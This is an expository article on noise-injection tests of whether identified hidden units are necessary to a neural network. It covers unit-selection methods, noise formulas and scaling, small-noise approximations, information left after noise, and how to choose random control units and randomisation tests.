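# Noise-injection tests of whether identified hidden units are necessary to a neural network

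## What the test asks of a hidden unit

A noise-injection test checks whether particular hidden units matter to the task a trained neural network performs. Researchers first pick out units that seem to carry a concept or serve the task. They then add random values to those units while the network runs, do the same to randomly chosen units, and compare how far performance falls in each case. A much larger fall for the units they picked out is evidence that the network depends on them. Interpretability researchers, who study what networks learn internally and how they produce their outputs, need the test because the usual ways of picking out a unit show what information it holds but not whether the rest of the network uses that information.

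### Units, activations and weights

An artificial neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, from an input layer that holds the data to an output layer that holds the answer. A hidden unit, often called a neuron, is one element of a layer between those two. For a given input, the unit produces one number, its activation. In the simplest designs, it multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The unit's outgoing weights determine how much its activation affects the next layer.

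The networks studied vary greatly in size. In *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, Hintze and Adami (2023) used a network that reads handwritten digits, with 784 inputs (one per pixel), 20 hidden units and 10 outputs (one per numeral). In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied language models with between 229,376 and 350,208 hidden units of the kind they tested.

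The supplement to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network small enough to work by hand. It takes three single-digit numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, and outputs their sum. Its three hidden units have activations *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k* and *k*, and their outgoing weights are 0, 1 and 0. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the activations are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. Adding 0.7 to the *i* + *j* unit leaves the output at 9, because that unit's outgoing weight is zero. Adding 0.7 to the *i* + *j* + *k* unit changes the output to 9.7.

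### How researchers pick out units

The most direct method is to look for selectivity, meaning that a unit responds differently to different classes of input. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) used a simple version in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. To find units for verb tense, they averaged each unit's activation over all past-tense words, did the same for each other tense, and ranked the units by the differences between those averages.

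Correlation is a similar measure, which scores a unit highly if its activation rises and falls with some quantity of interest. That quantity need not be a human concept. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) correlates units across different translation models, on the hypothesis that different models learn similar properties and so develop similar important units.

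A third approach trains a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from the activations. A linear probe assigns each unit a weight, and the units with the largest weights, positive or negative, rank highest (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi's 2021 survey, *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*). However, a probe's accuracy depends partly on the kind of probe used. Antverg and Belinkov compared two kinds across 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. In roughly half of them, one kind of probe could do better with units in random or even reversed order than the other kind did with its own best-ranked units.

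Mutual information measures how much a unit's activation *X* reduces uncertainty about a variable *Y*. It is defined as I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, and it is zero when *X* and *Y* are unrelated. *Opening the black box of neural nets* (2018) uses mutual information because, unlike a correlation coefficient, it also detects nonlinear relations. For example, a unit that is active for very small and very large values of *Y* but quiet for middling ones can have a correlation near zero with *Y* and still carry substantial information about it.

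All of these scores use a unit's activations, with or without labels, but not its outgoing weights or the network's output. In the hand-sized network, a probe recovers *i* + *j* without error from the unit that holds it, and the mutual information between the two is as high as it can be, yet the unit contributes nothing to the answer. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) makes the general point that a probe can reveal a correlation with a property without revealing whether the model uses that property in its predictions. Real networks may well contain such unused information; *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never use. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes a similar gap for class selectivity, which had little relation to a unit's importance in image classifiers.

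The scores can also miss units that matter. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) includes a case of units that are uninformative individually but informative together. For example, if two units each switch on or off at random and the correct answer depends only on whether they match, neither unit alone has any mutual information with the answer, but both are necessary to the network.

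Some newer methods rank units by an estimate of their effect on the output, which answers part of the objection, but different methods give different estimates. Li and Subramani applied two of them to the same tasks in the same models, and the selected sets of units had an overlap of only 0.16, on a scale from 0 (no units in common) to 1 (identical sets). At least one of the methods must be leaving out units that the other ranks as important, and only an intervention on the network can help to decide between them.

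### The four steps

Researchers identify units using one set of data. They then run the network on a second set, not used in the selection, while injecting noise into those units. They repeat the run with noise in an equal number of random units instead, and compare how much accuracy falls or how much loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rises in each run.

Among hundreds of thousands of units, some will line up with a concept in any one sample by chance. Keeping the two data sets separate guards against this, because a unit that matched by chance has no advantage on fresh data. Disrupting any part of a network also takes away some of its capacity, so the random units are needed to show how far performance would have fallen anyway.

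Li and Subramani's study is a close recent match to this design, except that they set activations to zero instead of adding noise. They studied six tasks, from addition to general-knowledge questions, and selected units on 1,000 examples of each task. In their main setting a unit joined a task's set if it ranked in the top 10% by estimated effect on at least half of the examples. They measured accuracy on 200 other examples, and drew control units from outside the set, matched in number and type. Their score for necessity is:

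(accuracy with control units disrupted − accuracy with identified units disrupted) ÷ accuracy of the intact network

Suppose a network gets 96% of cases right when intact, 90% when random units are disrupted, and 50% when the identified units are disrupted. The score is (90 − 50) ÷ 96, or about 0.42. A score near zero means the identified units were no more important than randomly chosen ones.

That can happen even when the selection looks convincing. Li and Subramani ran the same analysis on larger components, the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that make up each layer. For a Boolean logic task, the analysis selected largely the same components from one example to the next, but zeroing them did little more harm than zeroing the controls. On most of the other tasks, the score was clearly positive.

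The reasoning behind the test comes from neuroscience, where researchers have long inferred what a brain region does from what a patient or an animal can no longer do after damage to it. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, explain that a deficit after a lesion indicates that the behaviour needed the region, whereas brain imaging only associates the two. A more elaborate form of this evidence is the double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one behaviour and spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) applies the same approach to artificial units, and a 2003 method called informational lesioning used noise as the lesion. Artificial networks are easier to study this way because an experimenter can reach every unit and undo the damage afterwards,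 but the old difficulties of interpretation remain. In the Sprague effect, for example, a second lesion partly or completely restores a behaviour that a first lesion had disrupted, which makes it hard to argue that the behaviour needed the first region.

Noise is also used in training, for a different purpose. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Hintze and Adami describe the common belief that this involves all the weights in the task, which makes the network more robust and prevents overfitting (learning the training examples too closely to handle new ones). Dropout is meant to improve the network, and the weights adapt to it. In a noise-injection test the weights stay fixed, as they do in the lesion experiments of *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*,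 where the researchers silenced units only after training so that the network could not compensate. Dropout increases redundancy, so a network trained with it may tolerate a disturbance that would severely impair one trained without it. Anyone comparing test results across networks should therefore know how each was trained.

### Four claims about a unit

"This unit matters" can mean at least four things. The unit *carries information* about a concept if its activation helps to predict the concept. The output is *sensitive* to the unit if changing its activation changes the output. The unit is *necessary* if the network performs the task worse without the unit's normal activity. It is *sufficient* if it supports the task when all the other units are disrupted.

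A unit can carry information without affecting the output, affect the output without carrying information, or be sufficient without being necessary. The unit holding *i* + *j* carries information, but the output is insensitive to it. A unit that produces the same number for every input carries no information, but noise in it will still disturb the output if its outgoing weights are large. If two units hold the same information, each may be sufficient, in which case neither is necessary. In the network whose answer depends on whether two units match, both units are necessary, but neither is sufficient on its own.

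In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) place interpretability claims on a ladder taken from the theory of causation. Observation supports claims about association, such as the claim that a unit carries information. Claims about what happens when somebody changes the unit require an intervention, and evidence of association is not enough. A further rung holds claims about what would have happened on one particular input under an intervention that nobody performed, which an average over a test set does not establish.

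Noise injection measures sensitivity, or how much the output changes when noise is added to a unit. To argue that the unit is necessary, a researcher also has to show that the change made performance on the task worse, that the noise was strong enough to drown out the unit's normal signal, and that the damage was much greater than that caused by adding noise to random units. Testing sufficiency requires a different experiment, which disrupts everything except the identified units. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes a similar distinction, treating ablation as evidence of necessity and steering as evidence of sufficiency, with controls needed for both. Ablation is the general term for removing or replacing a unit's contribution, while steering pushes activations in a chosen direction to see whether a behaviour appears.

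### Necessary for what, and under what conditions

A hidden unit is necessary only relative to a particular task, data set, measure of damage and intervention, and changing any of these can change the result.

The choice of task matters because the network relies on some units more widely than others. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* describes a small image classifier in which some single units mattered to overall performance and others to only one class. A unit that the network uses for many tasks can easily be mistaken for one specific to the task being tested. When Li and Subramani zeroed the heads and blocks that one of their methods had selected for a task, accuracy on that task fell, on average, only 0.7 percentage points more than when they zeroed the sets selected for other tasks. The individual units they tested were much more task-specific.

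Joshi and colleagues point out that a set of components can look decisive on a test set but prove brittle when the inputs change. A finding that a unit is necessary therefore applies only to the kind of input used in the test.

The choice of measure can change what a result means as well as its size. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), the researchers disabled 5,228 units that they had linked to grammatical categories, about 1.1% of the units in the model. The predicted next word changed its part of speech 41.2% of the time on average, against about 3.6% when they disabled equally many random units in each layer. A different part of speech is not necessarily a mistake, since many sentences can continue with either a noun or an adjective. The figure is therefore better evidence that the predictions are sensitive to these units than that the model needs them. Accuracy,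 by contrast, can miss an effect. If a disturbance makes the right answer less probable but leaves it ranked first, the loss rises while accuracy stays the same.

Finally, whether a unit counts as necessary can depend on how one intervenes on it. Fakhar and Hilgetag evolved a small network to play the arcade game Space Invaders and then silenced its units one at a time. Silencing one unit, along with all 11 of its connections, had little effect on the score. Cutting only that unit's connection to itself, while leaving the rest of the unit running, did more damage than any other single lesion. Noise also leaves the unit running but corrupts its signal, so a noise test can give a different result from removing the unit.

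## How noise is added to a hidden unit, and how much

How badly noise corrupts a hidden unit's signal depends on the noise formula, the size of the noise, and whether the researcher adds it before or after the unit's activation function, the nonlinear function the unit applies to its weighted sum. Two tests of the same units can give different results because of any of these choices.

### Four formulas

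Let *h* be a unit's activation on a given input. Let *e* be a random number with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, usually from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Additive noise replaces *h* with

*h* + *e*

and so disturbs the unit by the same amount, on average, whatever its activation. Multiplicative noise replaces *h* with

*h* × (1 + *e*)

which makes the disturbance proportional to the activation. With σ = 0.5, an activation of 10 typically moves by about 5, and an activation of 0.1 by about 0.05. An activation of exactly zero does not move at all. This matters in the many networks that use the rectified linear function (ReLU), which gives zero for every negative sum. If a ReLU unit marks a concept by switching on, multiplicative noise changes the strength of the mark, but it can never switch the unit on when the concept is absent.

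A third option discards *h* and substitutes a random number that has nothing to do with the current input. Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin, in *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*, did this to small networks that controlled simulated agents. The agents had to stand on food for an exact number of steps before eating it, and each neuron in their networks either fired or stayed silent at each step. Under "stochastic lesioning", a neuron fired at random but kept its usual overall firing rate. A neuron that normally fired on 30% of steps would still do so, at moments unrelated to anything the agent had sensed or counted. The rest of the network therefore received the usual average input from the neuron and no information. (If the substitute is the unit's own activation on another input, the intervention is resampling.)

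The fourth option applies the noise to the unit's weights, replacing each weight *w* with *w* × (1 + *e*). Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) used it in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* to test whether damaging LLaVA 1.6, a language model that also accepts images, would produce the naming errors of people with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke. In each experiment, they damaged one of the model's 40 layers. A "unit" in this study was one position in the list of 5,120 numbers that each layer passes to the next, and damaging it meant altering all the weights in the layer that line up with that position. The researchers chose between 10% and 100% of the positions at random and set σ between 1.1 and 2.0. This damage is severe, since about 18% of the affected weights change sign at σ = 1.1 and about 31% at σ = 2.0.

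Weight noise and activation noise are hard to compare, even at the same σ. Researchers usually draw weight noise once and keep it for a whole test, but draw activation noise afresh for every input. A single draw of noise on a unit's outgoing weights changes the constant factor by which *h* is multiplied before it reaches each receiving unit. All the information in *h* survives, and the damage arises because later weights are suited to the old factor. Noise on incoming weights can swamp a sum whose terms nearly cancel. Suppose two inputs contribute +5 and −4, for a sum of 1. Noise of 10% on each weight typically moves the sum by 0.1 × √(25 + 16), or 0.64, whereas multiplicative noise of 10% on the sum itself moves it by only 0.1.

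### Before or after the activation function

If *z* is a unit's weighted sum and *f* its activation function, we can add noise *e* after the activation function, giving *f*(*z*) + *e*, or before it, giving *f*(*z* + *e*). The difference is large for the sigmoid, *f*(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)). Its slope is never more than 0.25, so small noise in the sum reaches the activation at a quarter of its size or less. At *z* = 4, where the curve is nearly flat, less than 2% of the noise reaches the activation. Even very large noise in the sum cannot push the activation outside the range from 0 to 1, but noise added after the sigmoid can.

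Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026), in *Internal noise in deep neural networks*, measured how much this matters. They were interested in networks built from physical devices such as lasers, which are noisy by nature, but ran the experiments on simulated networks. They trained sigmoid networks to read handwritten digits, then tested them with noise in one hidden layer at a time. They drew a new noise value for each unit and each image, with variance 2*D*, where *D* is the noise intensity. Each reported accuracy is an average over 10 runs through the test images.

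The simplest network had one hidden layer of 20 units and classified 94.2% of test images correctly without noise. Additive noise after the activation function barely affected accuracy up to *D* = 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.14), but reduced it to 31.6% at *D* = 1 (a standard deviation of 1.4). Multiplicative noise began to reduce accuracy only at around *D* = 0.1, and accuracy at *D* = 1 was still 47.8%. Much of the difference between the two types of noise arises because a sigmoid activation is always below 1, so multiplying it by *e* gives a smaller disturbance than adding *e* would.

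Both kinds of noise did less damage when applied before the activation function than after it. Multiplicative noise was more harmful than additive noise before the function, whereas additive noise was more harmful after it. The likely reason is that weighted sums can be much larger than 1. Multiplicative noise disturbs a sum above 1 or below −1 more than additive noise of the same intensity does.

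The researchers also compared networks of different depths. When noise was added after the activation function, the first hidden layer was the most vulnerable. Maksimov and colleagues attribute this to the weights that follow. In their analysis, each layer of weights multiplies the variance of the noise by the number of sending units times the average squared weight. In the network with three hidden layers of 20 units, those factors were 13.3, 17.0 and 23.8. Noise in the first hidden layer passes through all three layers of weights, while noise in the last hidden layer passes through only the final one. The explanation seems incomplete because the factors leave out the sigmoids along the way. A sigmoid multiplies the variance of a small disturbance by at most 0.25², or 1/16, and 13.3 ÷ 16 is 0.83, so small noise could shrink on its way through the second hidden layer. When additive noise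 entered before the activation function, the layers' order of vulnerability changed, and the weights no longer predicted which layer was most vulnerable.

Networks with hidden layers of 350, 250 and 200 units withstood noise better than networks with 10, 20 or 30 units per layer. The researchers attributed this to averaging, because each unit in the next layer sums many noisy activations and their independent errors partly cancel. They then produced the same effect deliberately by replacing each unit with three copies and averaging their outputs, which improved accuracy under noise at both injection points.

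The study added noise to whole layers, so it cannot show whether any particular unit is necessary. But it implies that a comparison of identified and control units needs the same kind of noise for both groups, at the same injection point and in the same layers. Otherwise the position of the noise could cause a difference between the groups that has nothing to do with the units.

The numbers also come from sigmoid networks, and ReLU networks may behave quite differently. A ReLU passes noise at full strength when the sum is well above zero and blocks it when the sum is well below. Near zero, it also raises the average activation. If the sum is 0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the ReLU turns negative draws into zeros and keeps positive ones, so the average activation rises from 0 to about 0.4.

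### Scaling the noise to the unit

Activations vary in size from unit to unit, so the same noise can overwhelm one unit and barely affect another. Suppose one unit's activation has a standard deviation of 0.1 across the data and another's has a standard deviation of 10. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 is ten times the first unit's normal variation and a tenth of the second's. A test at this noise level would provide little evidence about whether the network needs the second unit, because the noise would leave nearly all of that unit's signal intact.

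The alternative is to measure the standard deviation, *s*, of each unit's activation on a reference data set and set σ to a chosen multiple of it, as Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) did in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*. At a multiple of 1, the noise added to each unit is as large as the unit's normal variation, so a unit whose activation never changes receives no noise.

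Scaling the noise to each unit's standard deviation equalises the signal-to-noise ratio but makes the absolute size of the disturbance unequal. This could bias a comparison, since a method that looks for large differences between classes will tend to pick units with large standard deviations. Fixed noise masks less of the signal in those units than in the controls, while scaled noise disturbs them more in absolute terms and may do more damage for that reason alone. Scaled noise is the better choice for testing necessity, because the argument depends on masking the unit's signal, but the control units should then have similar standard deviations to the identified ones.

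Scaling noise to a unit's standard deviation can still fail if the unit is rarely active. For example, a unit with an activation of 5 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so noise at a multiple of 1 has σ = 0.5. The gap between "on" and "off" is ten times that, and later layers could distinguish the two almost without error. Hiding the difference would take noise roughly ten times stronger. Units that respond to one specific concept often have activations like this, so the distribution of a unit's activations is worth checking before choosing a noise level.

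### What small noise measures

When the noise is small, a short calculation gives its effect. Let *y* = *g*(*h*) be the network's output as a function of one unit's activation, with everything else about the input held fixed. For small *e*, the output is close to a straight line:

*g*(*h* + *e*) ≈ *g*(*h*) + *g*′(*h*) × *e*

The only random term on the right is *g*′(*h*) × *e*, so

variance of the output ≈ σ² × *g*′(*h*)²

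The researcher chooses the noise variance. The experiment measures the squared derivative, which reflects how steeply the output changes as the unit's activation moves from its current value. In the network that adds three digits, the derivative is 1 for the unit holding *i* + *j* + *k* and 0 for the unit holding *i* + *j*.

The loss needs one more term. If *L*(*h*) is the loss as a function of the activation, then

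*L*(*h* + *e*) ≈ *L*(*h*) + *L*′(*h*) × *e* + ½ *L*″(*h*) × *e*²

The average of *e* is zero, so the middle term drops out when one averages over many draws. The average of *e*² is σ², which leaves

expected rise in loss ≈ ½ σ² × *L*″(*h*)

Here the experiment measures the second derivative of the loss, which is how sharply the loss curves. If the digit-adding network uses squared error as its loss, the second derivative with respect to the *i* + *j* + *k* unit is 2, and noise with σ = 0.7 raises the expected loss by 0.7², or 0.49.

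The second derivative can also be negative, in which case a little noise lowers the expected loss. This can happen in any hidden layer of an ordinary classifier except the last, where the loss never curves downwards as a function of the activations.

When small, independent noise is added to several units, the expected rise in loss is approximately the sum of ½σ² × *L*″ over the units. Small noise therefore cannot reveal that two units compensate for each other or work only in combination. Those interactions appear in the terms that the approximation leaves out, which become important only as the noise grows.

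A small-noise test therefore measures local sensitivity, and it can miss a unit on which the output depends completely. Suppose *h* is always either 1 or −1, and a later sigmoid unit computes *f*(10*h*), which is almost exactly 1 when *h* = 1 and almost exactly 0 when *h* = −1. Noise with σ = 0.1 keeps *h* close to its original value, where the sigmoid is flat, so the output hardly changes. With σ = 2, about 31% of draws reverse the sign of *h*, and the output reverses with it.

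A researcher could also compute these derivatives directly by backpropagation, and some selection methods rank units by similar quantities. If a researcher selects units this way and then tests them with small noise, the test largely repeats the selection, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that the units are necessary.

### How much of the signal survives

Small noise is not enough to support a claim of necessity, so a researcher needs to know how much noise would be. Information theory can be used to work this out by treating the noisy unit as a channel, meaning a line that delivers a corrupted copy of a message. The message is *h* and the delivered copy is *h* + *e*. The mutual information between them measures how much information about *h* remains available to the rest of the network.

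Assume that *h* has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation *s*. The noisy activation is then also Gaussian, with variance *s*² + σ². A Gaussian variable with variance *v* has an entropy of ½ log₂(2π*ev*) bits, where *e* in this one formula is the constant 2.718. The mutual information is the entropy of the noisy activation minus the entropy of the noise alone, and the constants cancel:

information left = ½ log₂(1 + *s*²/σ²)

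| Noise level (σ) | Information left (bits) | Correlation between original and noisy activation |
|---|---|---|
| *s*/10 | 3.33 | 0.995 |
| *s*/2 | 1.16 | 0.89 |
| *s* | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2*s* | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 10*s* | 0.007 | 0.10 |

Additive noise degrades a unit's signal but never reduces its information to zero, whereas replacing the signal with an unrelated random number destroys it completely. Noise as large as the unit's own variation (σ = *s*) still leaves half a bit, which is enough for later layers to do much better than guess. If performance survives noise at this level, the network may therefore still be relying on the unit.

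For any activation with standard deviation *s*, Gaussian or not, the formula gives an upper bound on the information that survives the noise, but not the fraction that survives, which can be close to 100%. For example, the rarely active unit described earlier carries only about 0.08 bits without noise, and it keeps nearly all of that information at σ = *s*.

Later layers can also recover a signal by averaging. A language model runs each hidden unit once for every token (a word or piece of a word), and a unit that tracks something stable, such as the language of the text, may produce much the same activation at every token. If the researcher draws new noise for each token, a later layer can cut the noise variance to a sixteenth by averaging over 16 tokens. At σ = 2*s*, this raises the surviving information from 0.16 bits to 1.16, the same as for a single activation at σ = *s*/2. Using the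 same draw of noise for the whole text would prevent this.

### Damage curves and repeated draws

No single noise level is right for every unit, so researchers often run the test at several increasing levels and plot performance against them. Accuracy usually stays flat at first, because a small disturbance changes the answer only on inputs where the network was already close to choosing a different one. Maksimov and colleagues found this plateau below *D* = 0.01. The loss changes in proportion to σ² at low noise levels, so it has no such plateau.

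Comparing identified units with control units is informative only at intermediate noise levels. Very low noise does no harm in either group, and very high noise in either may reduce the network to chance performance, particularly if each group is a large part of its layer. A real difference should appear across a range of intermediate levels. A gap at one level that the researcher chose after seeing the curves is much less convincing.

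The curve need not fall steadily. *Harnessing the Power of Noise* (Abdolazimi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reviews stochastic resonance, in which a system performs best at an intermediate noise level. This can occur when a signal is too weak to cross a threshold. Suppose a later unit responds only to activations above 1, and the unit feeding it gives 0.8 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent. Without noise, the later unit never responds. With σ = 0.5, it responds about 34% of the time when the concept is present and 2% of the time when it is absent, so its response carries some information about the concept. With σ = 5, the two rates are 48% and 42%, and most of that information is lost. Training should remove many such mismatches by adjusting the weights, so a marked peak would be surprising in a well-trained network. But a small improvement at low noise is possible and does not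 by itself mean that the experiment has gone wrong.

Each point on a damage curve also varies somewhat with the particular noise drawn. Averaging over repeated draws divides the standard error by the square root of the number of draws. If accuracy varies between draws with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the average of 10 draws has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and the average of 50 draws about 0.4.

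The number of draws a test needs depends on whether the noise is added to activations or weights. Activation noise that changes with every input partly averages out over a large test set, but each draw of weight noise produces one damaged network, and testing on more images only measures that network more precisely. Yang and colleagues tested each of their 4,000 combinations of layer, proportion of units and noise level with 50 draws, for 200,000 experiments in total.

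### Informational lesioning

The 2003 method of informational lesioning treated a lesion as a noisy channel. It was meant to measure how much each neuron in an evolved network contributed to the performance of the simulated agent the network controlled. Earlier work had found that such measurements depended strongly on how the neurons were disrupted. With informational lesioning, researchers could adjust the severity of the lesion from large down to arbitrarily small.

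Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin describe an early version of a framework called functional contribution analysis in *Who Does What?*. The researcher disables many different combinations of neurons and records the performance each time. An algorithm then chooses a contribution value for each neuron and a single rising curve that converts the sum of the intact neurons' values into a prediction of performance, making the predictions as accurate as possible. In a hand-built network of 10 neurons, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues fitted the values to 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations, disabling neurons by cutting their activity off from the rest of the network. The predictions for 230 test combinations had a correlation of 0.998 with the actual results. The method uses many combinations because disabling one neuron at a time can mislead. In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*,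 Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) concluded that even simple neuronal systems call for a more rigorous analysis of multiple lesions.

With informational lesioning, predictions for new lesions were more accurate at lower lesioning levels, and very small lesions could reveal a neuron's long-term effects on the network's functioning. As the lesioning level fell, the contribution values approached fixed limits, which the researchers took to reflect each neuron's importance in the intact network.

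The small-noise calculation suggests why the first and third of these might hold. The effects of small disturbances add up, so a framework that sums contributions should predict them well. These effects shrink towards zero with the noise, but their proportions stay the same. If the loss curves four times as sharply for one neuron as for another, noise in the first does four times as much damage at every small noise level. Long-term effects may have time to build up from a slight disturbance, because these agents act over many time steps, whereas a heavy lesion would disrupt the behaviour at once.

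If this account is right, the limit values measure sensitivity near the network's normal operation, which is narrower than importance in the everyday sense. In the example where *h* is always 1 or −1, the unit's limit value would be close to zero even though the output depends only on that unit.

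## Choosing the random control units and judging the difference

Researchers use random controls in a noise-injection test to rule out the possibility that corrupting any equal number of units would do as much damage as corrupting the identified ones. Whether the controls can rule this out depends on where the researcher draws them from and how many sets the researcher tests.

### Where the controls come from

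The simplest method is to draw the controls from the whole network, as Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) did in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. But damage has more effect in some layers than in others. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, damaged language models one layer at a time and found that lesions more than about 70% of the way through had almost no effect on the language errors they were counting. If a selection method favours early layers while the controls are spread evenly across all layers, nearly a third of the controls will be in layers where damage has little effect. The identified units will then look important even if they matter no more than other units in the same layers.

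Researchers can solve this problem by drawing as many controls from each layer as it has identified units. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, compared each group of units with random groups of the same size from the same layer. Such controls support a narrower claim, because they can show that the identified units matter more than other units in the same layer but not that their layer matters more than other layers. The method also fails when the identified units fill most of a layer, because any random set will then contain largely the same units.

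The units that the selection method ranked lowest are a poor substitute for random control units, because they make the comparison too easy. Suppose 20 of a layer's 100 units never activate and the other 80 are equally important. A method that ranks the 20 dead units last and orders the rest at random will show a large difference between its top 10 and its bottom 10. Most of that difference disappears when the top 10 are compared with 10 random units, of which about two will be dead. Lowest-ranked units are still useful for checking whether damage declines steadily from the top of a ranking to the bottom.

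### Matching on variance, mean activation and outgoing weight

Units in the same layer can still differ greatly in how much noise they pass on. Suppose the identified units have activations with a standard deviation of 2 and outgoing weights of 1.5, while the controls have a standard deviation of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 1. With noise equal to each unit's own standard deviation, an identified unit passes on a disturbance of 2 × 1.5 = 3, which is six times the 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 from a control. Since the loss rises with the square of a small disturbance, adding noise to the identified units could raise the loss 36 times as much, regardless of what information the units carry.

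It is better to choose controls that resemble the identified units, because changing the noise does not fix this imbalance. Fixed noise with σ = 1 would cut the imbalance from 6 to 1.5, but it would mask less of the signal in the identified units than in the controls. Raising the noise in the controls sixfold would equalise the disturbance, but it would leave only 0.02 bits of information in a Gaussian control unit, compared with 0.5 bits in an identified one.

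Mean activation needs matching too, mainly when the noise is multiplicative and so grows with the activation. One practical way is to sort each layer's units into bins by standard deviation, mean activation and outgoing weight. For a unit with many outgoing weights, the square root of the sum of their squares is a reasonable summary. The researcher then draws as many controls from each bin as there are identified units in that bin. Judging the difference properly takes many control sets, and picking the single closest match for every identified unit would give only one.

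A serious objection to matching is that high variance may be part of why a unit matters. In the example above, the factor of six applies to the units' ordinary signals as well as to the noise. An identified unit normally moves its receiving units by about 3 and a control moves them by about 0.5, so the next layer gets far more of its input from the identified unit. Training may have given the unit that large range because the task depends on it. Matched controls would then be other important units, and the comparison could hide a real effect.

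I think the right controls depend on the claim being tested. Unmatched controls can test whether the network depends on the identified units more than on typical ones. Controls matched for scale are needed to test whether it depends on them more than their scale alone would predict, which is closer to what researchers mean when they say a unit matters because of the concept it represents. It is sensible to report both comparisons. If the difference appears only with unmatched controls, the identified units may well be important, but other units of similar scale are just as important. If the identified units have such extreme values that no matches exist, the researcher should say so, because the data then cannot separate the two claims.

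### A randomisation test

Once there is a rule for drawing controls, the researcher can ask how often a random set would do as much damage as the identified one. The procedure is to draw *M* control sets, give each the same noise treatment on the same inputs, and count the number, *b*, that do at least as much damage as the identified units. The p-value is

*p* = (1 + *b*) ÷ (1 + *M*)

If 3 of 199 control sets do at least as much damage as the identified units, *p* = 4/200 = 0.02. With only 19 control sets, *p* cannot fall below 1/20, or 0.05, even if the identified units do far more damage than every control.

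The formula adds 1 to both counts because it treats the identified set as one more draw from the pool. If the selection method were no better than chance, the identified set would be equally likely to have any rank among the *M* + 1 sets. The simpler fraction *b*/*M* would give a p-value of zero whenever no control did as much damage as the identified set, and no finite number of draws can justify a p-value of zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) explains that the formula slightly overestimates the true probability, by just enough to account for the limited number of draws. By convention, ties count towards *b*, which makes the test conservative, as *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) notes. Ties are common when the test set is small, since accuracy on 200 examples can change only in steps of half a percentage point.

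This is a Monte Carlo test, in which the researcher samples from the distribution specified by the hypothesis of no effect. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) notes that people often confuse such tests with permutation tests, which rearrange the observed data. Here the hypothesis is that the identified set is a random draw from the control pool, so the pool should include the identified units, although excluding them may seem more natural.

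Suppose that one unit in a layer of 1,000 is vital and the other 999 are interchangeable. A selection method that picks 100 units at random has a 10% chance of including the vital one. When it does, and the controls exclude the identified units, no control set can contain the vital unit, so *b* = 0 and, with 199 control sets, *p* = 0.005. Random selection therefore produces this very low p-value one time in ten. If the controls are instead drawn from all 1,000 units, about 10% of the control sets also contain the vital unit, and *p* is about 0.1, as it should be. The distortion is small when the identified units are a tiny fraction of the pool. Controls from outside the identified set, like those of Li and Subramani, are still useful for estimating the size of the difference.

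### Four sources of variation

The measured damage varies with the noise draw, the test inputs, the control set and the trained network. Repeating the test while varying only one of these does not measure the spread due to the others.

Testing on many inputs does not make up for using only one control set. Suppose a network classifies 70% of 10,000 images correctly with noise in the identified units and 74% with noise in one control set. The standard error of the difference is about 0.6 percentage points, so the 4-point gap would be highly significant in a conventional test. This shows that the two sets of units differ in their effect, but not that the identified units differ from random sets in general. If accuracy across many control sets averages 72%, with a standard deviation of 5 points and a roughly bell-shaped distribution, about a third of random sets do at least as much damage as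 the identified one. A paired t-test over inputs, like those Verma and colleagues ran on 100 examples per language, measures how consistent a difference is across inputs, not across control sets.

The same reasoning helps in deciding how to use limited computing time. Suppose damage varies between control sets with a standard deviation of 5 points and between noise draws with a standard deviation of 3. Twenty runs on a single control set estimate the average damage from random sets with a standard error of √(25 + 9/20), or about 5.0 points. One run on each of 20 control sets reduces this to √((25 + 9)/20), or about 1.3. For the randomisation test, the identified set should get the same number of noise draws as each control set, so that chance affects them equally.

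Retraining the same architecture from different random starting weights produces a different network, in which a given unit usually has no obvious counterpart. To test whether a finding generalises, researchers therefore need to repeat both the unit selection and the noise test in each new network. Otherwise, the result is about one network, however many inputs and control sets they used.

### Held-out data, many tests and effect size

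A randomisation test assumes that the researcher did not use the damage being measured to choose the identified units. If a researcher drew 200 random sets, picked the one that did the most damage, and compared it with the other 199 on the same inputs, *p* would always be 0.005, barring ties. This is another reason to run the comparison on held-out data. Researchers should also settle the noise level and the matching rule before looking at the held-out results.

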